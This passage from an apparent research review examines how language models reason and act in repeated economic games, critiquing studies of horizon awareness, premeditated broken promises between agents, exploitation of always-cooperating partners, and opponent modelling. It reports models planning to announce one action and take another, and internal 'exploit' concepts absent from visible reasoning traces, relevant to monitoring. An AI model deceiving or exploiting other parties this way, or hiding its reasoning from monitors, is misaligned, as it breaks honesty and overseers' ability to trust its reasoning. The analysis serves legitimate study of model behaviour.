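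The figures for each company are less certain. In one table, Google's models mention the horizon in about 95 per cent of rationales and OpenAI's in 76 per cent. The combined counts from the separate settings, including a tournament that kept reintroducing the random player, give only 70 and 58 per cent. Google's models mention the horizon more often in both sets of figures.

A model can also mention the horizon in its rationale without using it. In the 75 per cent tournament, GPT-4o mini noted the high chance that the game would end and then wrote, "I will continue to cooperate, as this could foster trust". A coder counting mentions would record this as attention to the horizon, although the model argued for cooperation without allowing for how few rounds were likely to remain.

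Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the rationales determine the moves, mainly because the two are correlated. When OpenAI's models reasoned about an opponent that had just defected, they retaliated 76 per cent of the time. When they didn't, they never retaliated, although the sample contains only about 23 such cases. But the same correlation would appear if the move came first and the rationale only justified it, because a model that retaliates has an obvious reason to mention the defection it is retaliating against.

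The correlation between mentioning the horizon and cooperating was not consistent across tournaments. In the 25 per cent tournaments, Google's models cooperated in 63 per cent of the rounds in which they mentioned the horizon and 82 per cent of those in which they didn't. In the tournament with the reintroduced random player, the figures were 93 and 14 per cent. The opponent may explain some of this difference, because a model can justify defecting against a random player by citing its erratic record, without discussing the length of the game.

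Mistakes in the reasoning are better evidence, because they can affect the move. In the 75 per cent tournament, Gemini once calculated that the match would last four rounds on average. The correct average is 1.33; four would be correct if the chance of ending were 25 per cent. Gemini then argued for building a lasting relationship and cooperated. Of the 146 sampled rationales in which it mentioned the horizon in that tournament, this was the only one that ended in cooperation. Cooperation after this error is what one would expect if the calculation drove the choice.

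This is still only one case, and a model already inclined to cooperate might have produced the wrong number to justify cooperating. Payne and Alloui-Cros did not alter or remove any rationale, but they could have replaced "four" with "1.33" and let Gemini continue. If it had then defected, that would have shown that the wrong number led it to cooperate.

They also cite an OpenAI model that cooperated after claiming that both players had always cooperated, although the random player had just defected. This is weaker evidence, because GPT-4o mini cooperated after 18.5 per cent of such betrayals in the 25 per cent tournament, so cooperation there needs no special explanation.

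### Plans written before the promise

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, recorded what a model intended before it made its choice. They put five agents in a group and had them play one of six games for ten rounds. Each round has three stages:

1. Each agent privately writes which action it intends to take, what it will announce and how it will react to the others.
2. The agents publicly announce an action, one after another. Nothing binds them to it.
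3. Each agent sees all the announcements and makes its actual choice.

In the diner's dilemma, for example, five people split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish gives a diner 10 points of enjoyment and adds 8 to the bill, while the cheap one gives 5 and adds 2. Each diner pays only a fifth of the extra 6, so ordering the expensive dish always gives them 5 more points of enjoyment and adds only 1.2 to their share of the bill. But if all five order it, each ends up with 2 points, instead of the 3 they would get if all five ordered the cheap dish.

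An agent breaks its announcement if it announces "cheap" and orders "expensive", or the reverse. Shi and colleagues call the break premeditated if the agent's private plan already named the action it then took. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five were copies of the same model. The figures in brackets, calculated from the paper's counts, are the share of those breaks that were premeditated.

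| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 96.7% (over 99%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (over 99%) |
| El Farol bar | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the commons: overfishing empties a lake | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma: all lose unless someone gives up a point | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
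| Public goods | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3% (76%) | 0% | 25.0% (75%) |

In the three conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 99 per cent of the breaks were already in the plan. Across all eighteen conditions, the share is about 79 per cent. The paper's introduction also gives a figure of at least 96 per cent for GPT-5.2 in the El Farol game, but its own counts give 32 per cent. There is a minor inconsistency in how the paper treats the three games in which agents choose a number. Its formula counts a break as premeditated even if the final number matches neither the plan nor the announcement, but its text excludes such cases.

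GPT-5.2's low figure in the volunteer's dilemma makes sense, because the best choice in that game depends on whether somebody else will volunteer. An agent that changes its choice after the announcements is responding to new information. In the diner's dilemma, the announcements don't affect which dish gives the higher payoff, so the agent has no such reason to depart from its plan.

These plans are stronger evidence than Payne and Alloui-Cros's rationales, because an agent that writes its plan before anyone has announced anything can't be justifying a choice it has already made in that round. But they don't show that the plan caused the choice. The prompts for the announcement and the final choice both repeat the plan, which encourages the model to stick to it. All 126 conditions in the study include the planning stage, so there is no comparison with agents that made no plan. In the diner's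 dilemma, GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive dish in every round, and quite possibly would have done so without a written plan. The planning prompt also asks separately what the agent will do and what it will say, which may suggest to the model that the two can differ.

### A broken announcement is not always a betrayal

In the diner's dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick nearly always announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. Its groups earned 2.99 points per agent, almost the maximum for mutual cooperation. These false announcements meet Shi and colleagues' definition of premeditated deception, but they harmed nobody.

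GPT-5.2 did the opposite, announcing that it would order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one. The agents seem not to have expected cooperation from one another, so this was hardly exploitation, even though it looks more like betrayal. After each round they rated the other players from 1 ("will definitely defect/lie") to 5, and GPT-5.2's average rating in this game was 1.17.

Exploitation can also happen without a lie. When one Llama agent dined with four Claude agents and announced first, it earned an average of 0.02 points a round and they earned 2.62. Those payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap dish about half the time, while the Claude agents almost always ordered the expensive one. Claude's reported deception rate in this group was only 14 per cent, so most of its announcements were true, even in the rounds in which Llama ordered the cheap dish. Trust in announcements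 that the others did not honour therefore can't be the main reason for Llama's losses here, although Shi and colleagues give that explanation.

### Breaking does not rise near the end

If agents were saving their betrayals for the last round, they should break more announcements in round ten than in round nine. In Shi and colleagues' figures for the same-model groups, the rate of broken announcements falls between those rounds in twelve of the eighteen conditions, stays the same in two and rises by at most 4 percentage points in four. The average over all conditions is 70 per cent in round one, 46 per cent in round nine and 44 per cent in round ten. The clearest increase over time is GPT-5.2's in the volunteer's dilemma, where the rate rises from 10 per cent in round one to 38 per cent in round six and then levels off.

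This doesn't show that the models would ignore a known end, because nobody told them there was one. The planning prompt includes neither the total number of rounds nor the current round number. It carries over the agent's assessments of the other players from earlier rounds, but not its earlier plans. An agent that decided in round three to betray the group in round ten would have no record of that decision by round four, unless it had included it in an assessment.

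In this study, "premeditated" therefore means only that the agent wrote down its action a few steps before taking it, within the same round. That is much less than planning a last-round betrayal several rounds ahead.

### What a plan made in advance would look like

Evidence of a planned betrayal would be a model writing early in the game which round it will defect in, then cooperating until that round and defecting. For example, in round three of a ten-round game, a model might write that it will cooperate through round nine and defect in round ten, and then do so.

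None of these studies has counted such cases. Payne and Alloui-Cros's coders looked for any mention of the horizon, and Shi and colleagues recorded only plans for the current round. The change of vocabulary that Affonso found in Gemini 3's traces comes only in round ten, when the model defects. *The Memory Curse* (2026) quotes two traces from Llama 4 Scout in a repeated traveler's dilemma. In one, the model sees only the two most recent rounds and considers that undercutting its partner might bring retaliation in the next round. In the other, it sees eighty rounds and sums up a long run of steady cooperation. The paper treats both as strategic reasoning, but neither trace mentions a future round in which the model will defect.

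Affonso's ten-round games would be a better place to search, because the models knew the length and Gemini 3 Pro reliably defected at the end. A useful count must include the plans that the model abandoned and the defections that it never announced, as well as the plans that it carried out. For example, a model might write in advance that it will defect in round ten in 40 of 100 games, and do so in 38 of them, or 95 per cent. If it also defected in round ten in 57 of the other 60 games, the rate would again be 95 per cent, and the written plan would not help predict whether the model will defect.

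The experimenter could also change the length from ten rounds to twelve and check that the round named in the plan changes to match. The experimenter could then include the model's early plan in every later prompt in half the games and leave it out in the other half. If the model defects in the named round only when it can read the plan, the defection depends on the written plan. If it defects in that round either way, it may be reaching the same decision again at that point, or reacting to the round number.

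## Do models recognise a cooperative opponent and exploit it?

A player who wants to exploit a partner before the last round first has to find one who won't retaliate. Always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all cooperate until the player defects, so the player can only tell them apart by defecting and risking retaliation.

### The price of a test

The simplest test, defecting in round one and cooperating in round two, produces these moves:

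| Round | Player | Always-cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| 3 | Depends on round 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

If a player defects in round one, always-cooperate still cooperates in round two, while tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect. If the player then cooperates in round two, tit-for-tat copies that move in round three, but grim trigger never cooperates again. A player who meets a defection in round two therefore has to choose a move for round three before knowing which of these two it faces.

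Suppose the player cooperates in round three in that case. Once it knows its opponent, it defects to the end against always-cooperate and grim trigger, and cooperates with tit-for-tat until round ten. With the standard payoffs, it earns these totals over ten rounds:

| Plan | Always-cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, defect only in round 10 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Test in round 1 | 48 | 31 | 12 |
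| Test in round 5 | 40 | 31 | 20 |

(Defecting again in round three would save 1 point against grim trigger, for a total of 13, and lose 1 against tit-for-tat.)

If all three opponents are equally likely, the player averages about 30 points with the early test and 32 without it. If the player can rule out grim trigger, the test is worthwhile when the chance of always-cooperate exceeds 1 in 17. Waiting until round five reduces the possible loss but leaves fewer rounds to use what the player learns.

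Cooperating until round ten can therefore be sensible even for a model that can recognise an exploitable partner. Constant defection isn't evidence of recognition, since a model like GPT-5 Nano, which hardly ever cooperates, would take almost all of the 50 available points from always-cooperate without recognising anything. Defecting against always-cooperate while showing restraint towards partners who retaliate would be evidence of recognition.

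### Asking the model after every sentence

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube examined whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model, recognises and exploits a cooperative opponent. It played 250 games of thirty rounds, fifty against each of the five fixed strategies. The stated chance of another round was 70 per cent, so the model had no known last round to exploit.

The prompt also described the opponent as "fixed" and asked for the action that best served the model's long-run interest. Both make exploitation more likely, because the first suggests the opponent won't learn and the second encourages a selfish choice. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether the model can exploit a partner than of whether it would do so without encouragement.

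To follow the model's reasoning, Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut each trace off after every sentence and asked a multiple-choice question, either which of the five strategies the opponent was using (the belief probe) or whether to cooperate or defect (the action probe). They recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, and "belief" here means only that probability. The belief probe lists the five strategies, which the game prompt never does, so a model might pick the right one from the list without being able to name it unaided.

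The table compares the model's answers before it wrote any reasoning with its answers after the full trace. The best move is to defect against always-cooperate, always-defect, random and a grim trigger that has already been triggered. Against tit-for-tat and a grim trigger that has not been triggered, the best move is to cooperate.

| Opponent | Right opponent, before | Right opponent, after | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
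|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always-defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

This model usually defected against the always-cooperate opponent but would usually have cooperated without the written reasoning, so the reasoning does affect its move.

But only part of the improvement comes from recognising the opponent. Reasoning made the model more likely to defect even against tit-for-tat, where cooperating was the best move, so its chance of making the best move fell from 71 to 35 per cent. Against the random opponent, the model had an 87 per cent chance of making the best move, although it identified that opponent only about a quarter of the time.

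The remaining difference between opponents is the evidence for selective exploitation, and it grows during the game. In the first ten rounds, the model's average chance of defecting was 60 per cent against always-cooperate and 55 per cent against tit-for-tat. In the last ten, the figures were 98 and 73 per cent. Over the same period, the average probability the model gave to the correct answer for always-cooperate rose from 65 to 100 per cent.

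### From recognition to defection

In one game against an opponent that always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds, then defected in every remaining round. It finished with 136 points to the opponent's 21. Cooperating throughout would have earned it 90.

The model couldn't have known when it first defected that its opponent would always cooperate, because grim trigger would also have cooperated in the seven rounds of mutual cooperation. It could learn that this partner didn't retaliate only in the rounds that followed. Against grim trigger, the same moves would have earned 48 points. Defecting was still a reasonable gamble given the stated 70 per cent chance of another round. Defecting from then on is worth an average of 16.7 points against always-cooperate and 7.3 against either of the other two strategies, while continuing to cooperate is worth 10 against all three. Permanent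 defection therefore has the higher expected score if the chance of facing always-cooperate is above 2 in 7.

In round fourteen of a game against always-cooperate, the probes tracked the model as it identified its opponent's strategy. The first ten sentences of the trace mostly repeated the prompt. In the eleventh, the model noted that the opponent had cooperated in almost all rounds, and the probability of always-cooperate began to rise. It fluctuated as the model reread the record, then settled around the thirty-fourth sentence, which read "So regardless of my choice, the opponent has always Cooperated." Cooperation regardless of the model's choice distinguishes always-cooperate from the two strategies that retaliate. About five sentences later, the action probe switched to defection.

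Belief about the opponent usually settled before the choice between cooperating and defecting. Belief reached its final value at a median of 29 per cent of the way through the trace against always-defect, 40 per cent against always-cooperate, 67 per cent against random, 82 per cent against grim trigger and 88 per cent against tit-for-tat. The choice settled at a median of 98 per cent. For every opponent, changes in belief predicted later changes in choice better than changes in choice predicted later changes in belief, and the difference was largest for always-cooperate.

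This makes it less likely that the model chose first and then wrote the reasoning to justify its choice. It doesn't prove that the belief caused the choice, because a sentence restating the opponent's record could shift both, the belief immediately and the choice a little later. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also conclude that beliefs guide the decision but aren't its only cause.

They also removed sentences one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the model's predictions for the wording of each later sentence. For example, removing the eleventh sentence in round fourteen changed its predictions for the later sentences in which the belief settled. Across all the games, they found that most traces had three main steps: reviewing the record, forming and checking a guess about the opponent, and calculating the payoffs.

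This test kept the later sentences as the model first wrote them, so it shows which parts of the text depend on which, but not whether the model would have moved differently. A more direct test would replace the thirty-fourth sentence with a false statement that the opponent had retaliated, and let the model write the rest. If the model then cooperated, that would show that its original conclusion about the opponent had made it defect.

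### Losing track of tit-for-tat

When playing against tit-for-tat, the model had misidentified its opponent by the end of about half its reasoning traces. In 94.6 per cent of those traces, it had identified tit-for-tat correctly earlier on. In round ten of one game, the probability it gave to tit-for-tat twice rose to nearly 1 and fell sharply, then returned to 1 around sentence 50 of the trace. At sentence 67, the model returned to one of its own defections, in round three. By sentence 75, the probability of tit-for-tat had fallen close to zero and the model's probability of defecting had begun to rise.

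The 94.6 per cent figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, though it may seem to show that the model discarded what it knew. The model already answered tit-for-tat about half the time before it had written anything. A probability that swings this much over dozens of sentences will also favour the right answer fairly often by chance. A useful comparison would be the share of traces ending with the right answer that had been wrong along the way. If that share is also high, the model was indecisive.

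Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe the failure as premature commitment to a wrong belief. This description fits the game as a whole better than a single trace, because within a trace the model's belief about tit-for-tat typically settled only near the end. In later rounds, the model expressed less confusion whether or not its belief was right, and it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for always-defect.

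This mistake is partly due to the prompt, which shows only the ten most recent rounds. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the visible record is the same whether the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, always-defect or a grim trigger that has already been set off. Tirapongprasert and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases a model that assigns a low probability to the opponent's true strategy isn't necessarily reasoning incorrectly.

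A player in this position needs to reverse the earlier test, cooperating once to see whether the opponent cooperates in the following round, as tit-for-tat would. The player loses 1 point by doing this if the opponent is always-defect or grim trigger. If the opponent is tit-for-tat, returning to cooperation earns an average of 7 points at the stated 70 per cent chance of another round, compared with 3.3 for continuing to defect. So even when the player can't identify the opponent from the record, a modest chance that it is tit-for-tat is enough to justify the attempt.

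Defecting when unsure can still be sensible. For a player who is starting a game with a 70 per cent chance of another round and thinks the five opponents equally likely, always defecting earns 8.9 points on average, playing tit-for-tat 7.8 and always cooperating 7. The model's tendency to defect therefore suits the short game that the prompt described, but it did badly over the thirty rounds actually played. Against tit-for-tat, defecting for thirty rounds earns 34 points, while cooperating throughout earns 90.

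### Words that appear inside the model but not in its reasoning

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity with the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and this method estimates which words the activity in a given layer is likely to lead to later. In round seventeen of a game against tit-for-tat, words such as "exploit" appeared in the readout 605 tokens before the first of them appeared in the trace. Across all the games, such words appeared in the readout but nowhere in the trace in about 74 per cent of rounds.

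They divided each trace into forty equal parts and found that the readout contained such words in an average of 22.7 per cent of parts against always-cooperate, 25.4 per cent against random and 13.9 per cent against always-defect. This could mean that the model had recognised an opponent it could exploit.

But the words in the readout don't show who is exploiting whom. In round seventeen, the model's trace was about the opponent "trying to exploit my behavior". A random opponent also defects half the time, so the words could refer to the opponent exploiting a cooperating model. The readout is evidence that the trace leaves things out, which matters to anyone who monitors models by reading their reasoning. Showing that these hidden concepts lead to exploitation would require suppressing them and checking whether the model stopped defecting.

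Together, the probes and the moves are good evidence that this model can learn that a partner never retaliates and then exploit it for the rest of a game. But the evidence comes from one mid-sized model, and larger models may not behave the same way. Affonso describes Anthropic's frontier models as cooperating 100 per cent of the time against an always-cooperate partner in the standard ten-round prisoner's dilemma. At that rate, they never defected to test the partner or to gain the extra 2 points in round ten.

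### When the opponent changes strategy

A model that tracks its opponent should detect a change in the opponent's strategy. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) tested this in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens of Game Theory*. After a tournament between language models and 240 programmed strategies from the research literature, they ran further games in which they switched the opponent's strategy partway through.

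In the tournament, the models often settled into mutual cooperation with highly cooperative opponents, and both sides earned about the same. The fixed-length games had 50 rounds, so against always-cooperate, a model would earn 150 points by cooperating throughout and 250 by defecting throughout. The models may not have recognised that they could exploit these opponents, or they may have preferred not to. The prompt named the game as an iterated prisoner's dilemma, which could have reminded the models of the well-known advice to cooperate first and retaliate when betrayed.

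The paper contradicts itself about how well models adapt to the switches. Its abstract and Microsoft's web page for the paper describe the models as "rivaling or surpassing human adaptability", but its introduction describes them as slower to adapt than people. The results support the abstract. The best-performing model took an average of 3.7 rounds to recover after a switch, and people took 5.4. The text also claims that people cooperated more than the model after the switch, but the table gives 62.3 per cent for people and 66.8 per cent for the model.

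The payoffs in the same table are a further problem. Against opponents that didn't switch, the model cooperated 81.4 per cent of the time and earned an average of 4.25. If that average is in points per round, it is impossible with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player can earn at most 3 points in a round in which it cooperates and 5 in a round in which it defects, so the average can't exceed 3.37 at that rate of cooperation.

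Measuring adaptation by how quickly a player's cooperation recovers is also problematic. When a cooperative opponent began to defect, the models' cooperation fell by about 20 per cent and then slowly rose again. Singh and colleagues treat the rise as the model finding a balanced response. But returning to cooperation loses points against an opponent that now always defects, so the cooperation of a perfectly adapted model would never recover.

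The human comparison involved only ten people, and the paper doesn't name the model they were compared with, so it can't establish whether models adapt faster than people. The most useful switch for studying exploitation would be from a retaliating opponent to one that always cooperates, because a model that kept testing its partner would find that it could now defect without retaliation. The paper plots a switch from defection to cooperation, but its text discusses only switches away from cooperation.

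### Identifying the model's own strategy

Researchers face the same identification problem when they try to identify a model's strategy. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained a program to do this from the moves alone. They generated games played by four known strategies: always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its move after earning 5 or 3 points and switches after earning 1 or 0.

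To allow for erratic play, they also trained the program on games in which each strategy made a random error 5 per cent of the time. The best version correctly identified the strategy in about 94 per cent of these games. They then applied the program to ten-round prisoner's dilemmas between language models and kept only the games in which it gave one strategy a probability above 0.9.

By this method, the most common strategy was win-stay-lose-shift for both Llama 3.1 405B (46.5 per cent) and GPT-4o (34.1 per cent). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was always-cooperate (31.7 per cent), followed by win-stay-lose-shift (29.6 per cent). Mistral Large's results were fairly even, ranging from 29.9 per cent for tit-for-tat to 19.7 per cent for always-defect.

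These percentages are hard to interpret because when two players cooperate for ten rounds, their moves fit always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift equally well. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues recognised this and gave such games all three labels, but a model whose games were all mutual cooperation would then appear to use each strategy a third of the time. Mistral Large's even spread may therefore come from games that couldn't distinguish the strategies, rather than from varied play.

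The method is also likely to miss last-round defection. A player who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth fits none of the four strategies exactly. With a 5 per cent error rate, about 40 per cent of ten-round games contain at least one error, so the program has been trained to overlook a single unexpected move. It would probably classify this player as following a cooperative strategy with one error. To detect last-round defection, the program would need a fifth strategy that defects only in the last round.

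The paper's interpretation of its results is also inconsistent. According to the conclusion, Llama often plays always-defect, but in the results its main strategy is win-stay-lose-shift. The main text links Arabic prompts to the most defection, followed by Vietnamese, while the appendix links English to the most defection and Vietnamese to the most unconditional cooperation.

A simpler approach is to measure how a model responds to its partner's last move. Affonso's reciprocity figures do this, but they are averaged over opponents, so they can't show whether the model singled out the opponent that always cooperates. Recording the model's moves separately for each programmed opponent would avoid the need to guess its strategy.

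### Opponent type and a known end together

To exploit its partners selectively near a known end, a model has to use both how many rounds remain and whether the partner retaliates. Testing for this requires varying both and reporting the results for each combination, which none of these studies does.

Four studies vary either the opponent or whether the end is known, but none shows whether the effect of a known end depends on the opponent. Affonso used thirteen programmed opponents and a known end at round ten, but combined all the opponents in the last-round figures and had no version with a hidden end. Singh and colleagues used both a known length of 50 rounds and a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round, but didn't report the two separately. Pal and colleagues compared a known end with a hidden one, but their models faced only other models, none of which defected before round ten.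 De Melo and colleagues reported last-round choices separately for a generous and an extortionate partner, but every game lasted twenty rounds.

Jung and colleagues also used generous and extortionate partners, but they varied whether the prompt included a piece of advice, not the horizon. Payne and Alloui-Cros varied only the chance that the game would end, so no round was known in advance to be the last.

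An experimenter could fill this gap by writing the history of the game, as Liu and colleagues did. In both versions of the history, the model has defected once, several rounds ago. In one, the partner kept cooperating. In the other, the partner retaliated once and then returned to cooperation, as tit-for-tat does after the model cooperates again. The prompt would then give one of three futures. A player who only wants points should respond as follows:

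| Partner's response to the earlier defection | This is the last round | Exactly three more rounds follow | 90% chance of another round each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept cooperating | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Retaliated once, then cooperated | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Only a model that uses both the known end and the partner's record would produce the full pattern. A model that uses only the known end would defect in the first column and cooperate everywhere else, while one that uses only the partner's record would defect throughout the top row and cooperate throughout the bottom row.

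Affonso's published data include every move, so anyone could already compare how each model treated always-cooperate and tit-for-tat in rounds nine and ten. But the comparison is informative only for models that defected early enough to see whether the opponent retaliated. Anthropic's frontier models apparently never defected against always-cooperate, so its moves would have looked the same to them as tit-for-tat's. Giving these models a written history that includes an earlier defection would show them how the opponent responds.

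## Is opponent modelling in these games theory of mind?

Most of the successes in these games have simpler explanations than theory of mind. For example, a model that works out that its partner never retaliates has learned something useful about the partner's behaviour, but perhaps nothing about the partner's beliefs, intentions or goals.

### Five explanations for the same success

The explanations below run from the simplest to the most demanding. Each needs evidence that the one above it can't account for.

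| Explanation | What the model does | Evidence that goes beyond the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered strategy | Recognises a familiar game and plays the usual advice for it | |
| Move frequencies | Counts the opponent's past moves and expects the most common one | In the same game, its play differs with the opponent's record |
| Classification | Works out which rule the opponent follows | It expects tit-for-tat to cooperate after its own cooperation, even if tit-for-tat has mostly defected so far |
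| Beliefs | Infers what the opponent thinks is true | Its forecast changes when the opponent's information changes but the record of moves does not |
| Beliefs about the model | Infers what the opponent expects the model itself to do | Its forecast changes with what the opponent has seen of the model |

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube probed for which of five programs the opponent was, so their probes could detect only classification of the opponent. In hide-and-seek, the only belief that matters to the opponent is about where the model will go next, so the two kinds of belief in the table coincide.

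### Changing a familiar game

A model may play the prisoner's dilemma by repeating what its training data contains about the game. To test this, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) altered the game in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Models up to Claude Sonnet 4 played sixteen rounds against other language models and simple programs, with payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 1. One version renamed the moves Stag and Hare, after another game, the stag hunt, but kept the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Another kept the names Cooperate and Defect but used stag-hunt payoffs, which gave each player 6 points for mutual cooperation and 4 for defecting against a cooperator, so a player who expects cooperation should cooperate.

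The new names hardly affected the stronger models, though Mistral Large became more erratic. With the new payoffs, many models moved towards cooperation, so they were not just repeating advice about the prisoner's dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 often remained cautious. Their caution is weak evidence that they were following a remembered strategy, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the stag hunt.

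Models showed clearer signs of relying on memorized answers in rock-paper-scissors. Georgousis and colleagues tripled the points at stake when rock meets paper. In equilibrium, a player then chooses scissors three fifths of the time, and rock and paper one fifth each. Many models still chose all three about equally, which is the textbook answer to the ordinary game.

The "opponent comprehension" measure can't show that a model understood its opponent in the prisoner's dilemma. It finds the round from which the model earns at least as much as the opponent in 90 per cent of the remaining rounds. A player who always defects never earns less than the opponent in any round, so it would appear to comprehend every opponent from round one.

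### Predicting the partner without using the prediction

In the 2023 preprint of their study, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 could predict a partner's choices without using those predictions to make its own. The game was the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game. If both players choose football, one gets 10 points and the other 7. If both choose ballet, the points are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. People often settle this by taking turns.

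GPT-4 played ten rounds with a program that alternated between the two options, and GPT-4 always chose the option worth more points to it. Their choices matched in five rounds, which earned GPT-4 50 points. It would have earned 85 by following the alternation. Yet when the experimenters asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round five on. When it made predictions as an observer of the same game, it was correct from round three on.

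Akata and colleagues then had GPT-4 forecast the other player's move before choosing its own. In the version published in 2025, they report that it alternated from round five (round six in the preprint), which raises its total to 71 points. They also had 195 people play against GPT-4. In the Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated with it more often when it forecast their move first. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly and people's scores did not change.

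Akata and colleagues describe the forecasting step as a way to make a model engage in theory of mind. Against the alternating program, however, GPT-4 only needed to spot a pattern, because the program had no beliefs and would have alternated whatever GPT-4 did.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 played against a program that defected in round one and cooperated afterwards. GPT-4 defected from round two onwards. When it was told beforehand what the program would do, it defected in every round, which earns the most, so the information changed only its first move. GPT-4 also did not change its play in the last round.

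Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, named the two abilities that did not occur together here. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do, and functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to them with a rational response. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the sum over all rounds of r\* − r, where r is what the player earned in a round and r\* is what the best response would have earned.

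Models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that made the same move every time. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player choosing at random would average 0 points per round, 1 less than the best response would earn.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
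| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |

Llama 2 70B played little better than chance even though its predictions were almost perfect. *DialToM* (2026) uses this distinction between prediction and play to design tests based on dialogue, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference a "Knowing-Doing Gap". However, the models in the table date from 2023, and newer ones can fail at a different point.

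### Opponents whose beliefs are on record

In *Beyond Successful Play* (October 2026), Xie and colleagues used hide-and-seek opponents whose beliefs they could look up. The simplest, ToM0, estimates how often the model chooses each option. ToM1 assumes that the model learns the way ToM0 does and works out what such a learner would do. ToM2 adds one more layer of this reasoning. Of the three comparison opponents, one chooses randomly with a bias, one repeats whatever has worked, and one plays win-stay-lose-shift.

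Xie and colleagues divide a round into a chain of five steps:

1. The history contains both players' past moves and the model's points.
2. A forecast gives the probability that the opponent will go left next.
3. The best response follows from the forecast and the role. A seeker should go where the opponent is more likely to be, and a hider should go the other way.
4. The model makes its move.
5. The two moves determine the payoff, which joins the history for the next round.

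The chain is a way of scoring play, and the model need not go through these steps internally. It shows why points are a poor measure of understanding. Suppose the opponent will go left with probability 0.9. A seeker who forecasts 0.55 goes left and earns the same as one who forecasts 0.9. If the true probability is 0.51, a forecast of 0.49 is off by only 0.02 but leads to the wrong move.

Training showed this difference. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 9,600 decisions labelled with the right move. In twenty matches of fifty rounds as seeker against ToM2, it lost an average of 13.5 points per match before training and won an average of 2.3 afterwards. As hider, its average loss fell from 14.4 points to 1.2. Another version trained to write down the opponent's strategy and next move before choosing its own also improved in both roles.

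The researchers then asked this second version what probability the opponent gave to each of the model's possible moves. They scored the answers by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the reported and true probabilities. Although this version played better, its error over six ten-round matches was 0.016, which is worse than the 0.011 it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time.

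GPT-5.4 did much better when it was given the opponent's beliefs than when it had to infer them. Xie and colleagues had it make the same 54 decisions, taken from six ten-round matches without their opening rounds, using either its own belief reports or the opponent's true beliefs. It chose the best action in 36 decisions (66.7 per cent) with its own reports and 52 (96.3 per cent) with the true beliefs. It also chose better with the true beliefs than with beliefs shuffled between decisions, so it was responding to their content.

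A correct belief about what an opponent expects is much of what a model needs to predict the opponent's move. An opponent that expects the model to look on the right will probably hide on the left, and a model can apply that rule without understanding how the opponent formed its expectation.

In a separate test with 24 matches and 216 decisions, GPT-5.4 had to infer the belief from the history alone. Its error was 0.027, compared with 0.013 for always guessing the same value. Its error in forecasting the next move was 0.059 when it reported a belief first and 0.064 when it did not, a difference that chance could explain.

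When given the opponent's exact rules, GPT-5.4 calculated the probability of the next move to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases. The histories also contained usable information, since a predictor trained on other matches made forecasts from them with an error of only 0.019. GPT-5.4 had no such training, so it shouldn't be expected to match that accuracy.

GPT-5.4 may have learned something even though it did worse than a constant guess of 0.5. The constant guess had a squared error of 0.013, so the true beliefs were typically only about 0.11 away from 0.5. If the true belief is 0.6 and the model reports 0.8, it has the direction right, but its squared error is four times that of the constant guess. The choice of move here depends on the direction. Even so, a third of GPT-5.4's choices were wrong when it used its own belief reports.

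GPT-5.4 also has a different weakness from Llama 2. Its forecasts were often wrong, but it always chose the best response to them in a pilot with 54 answers in each of three formats. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B, playing as seeker, named the best response to its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions.

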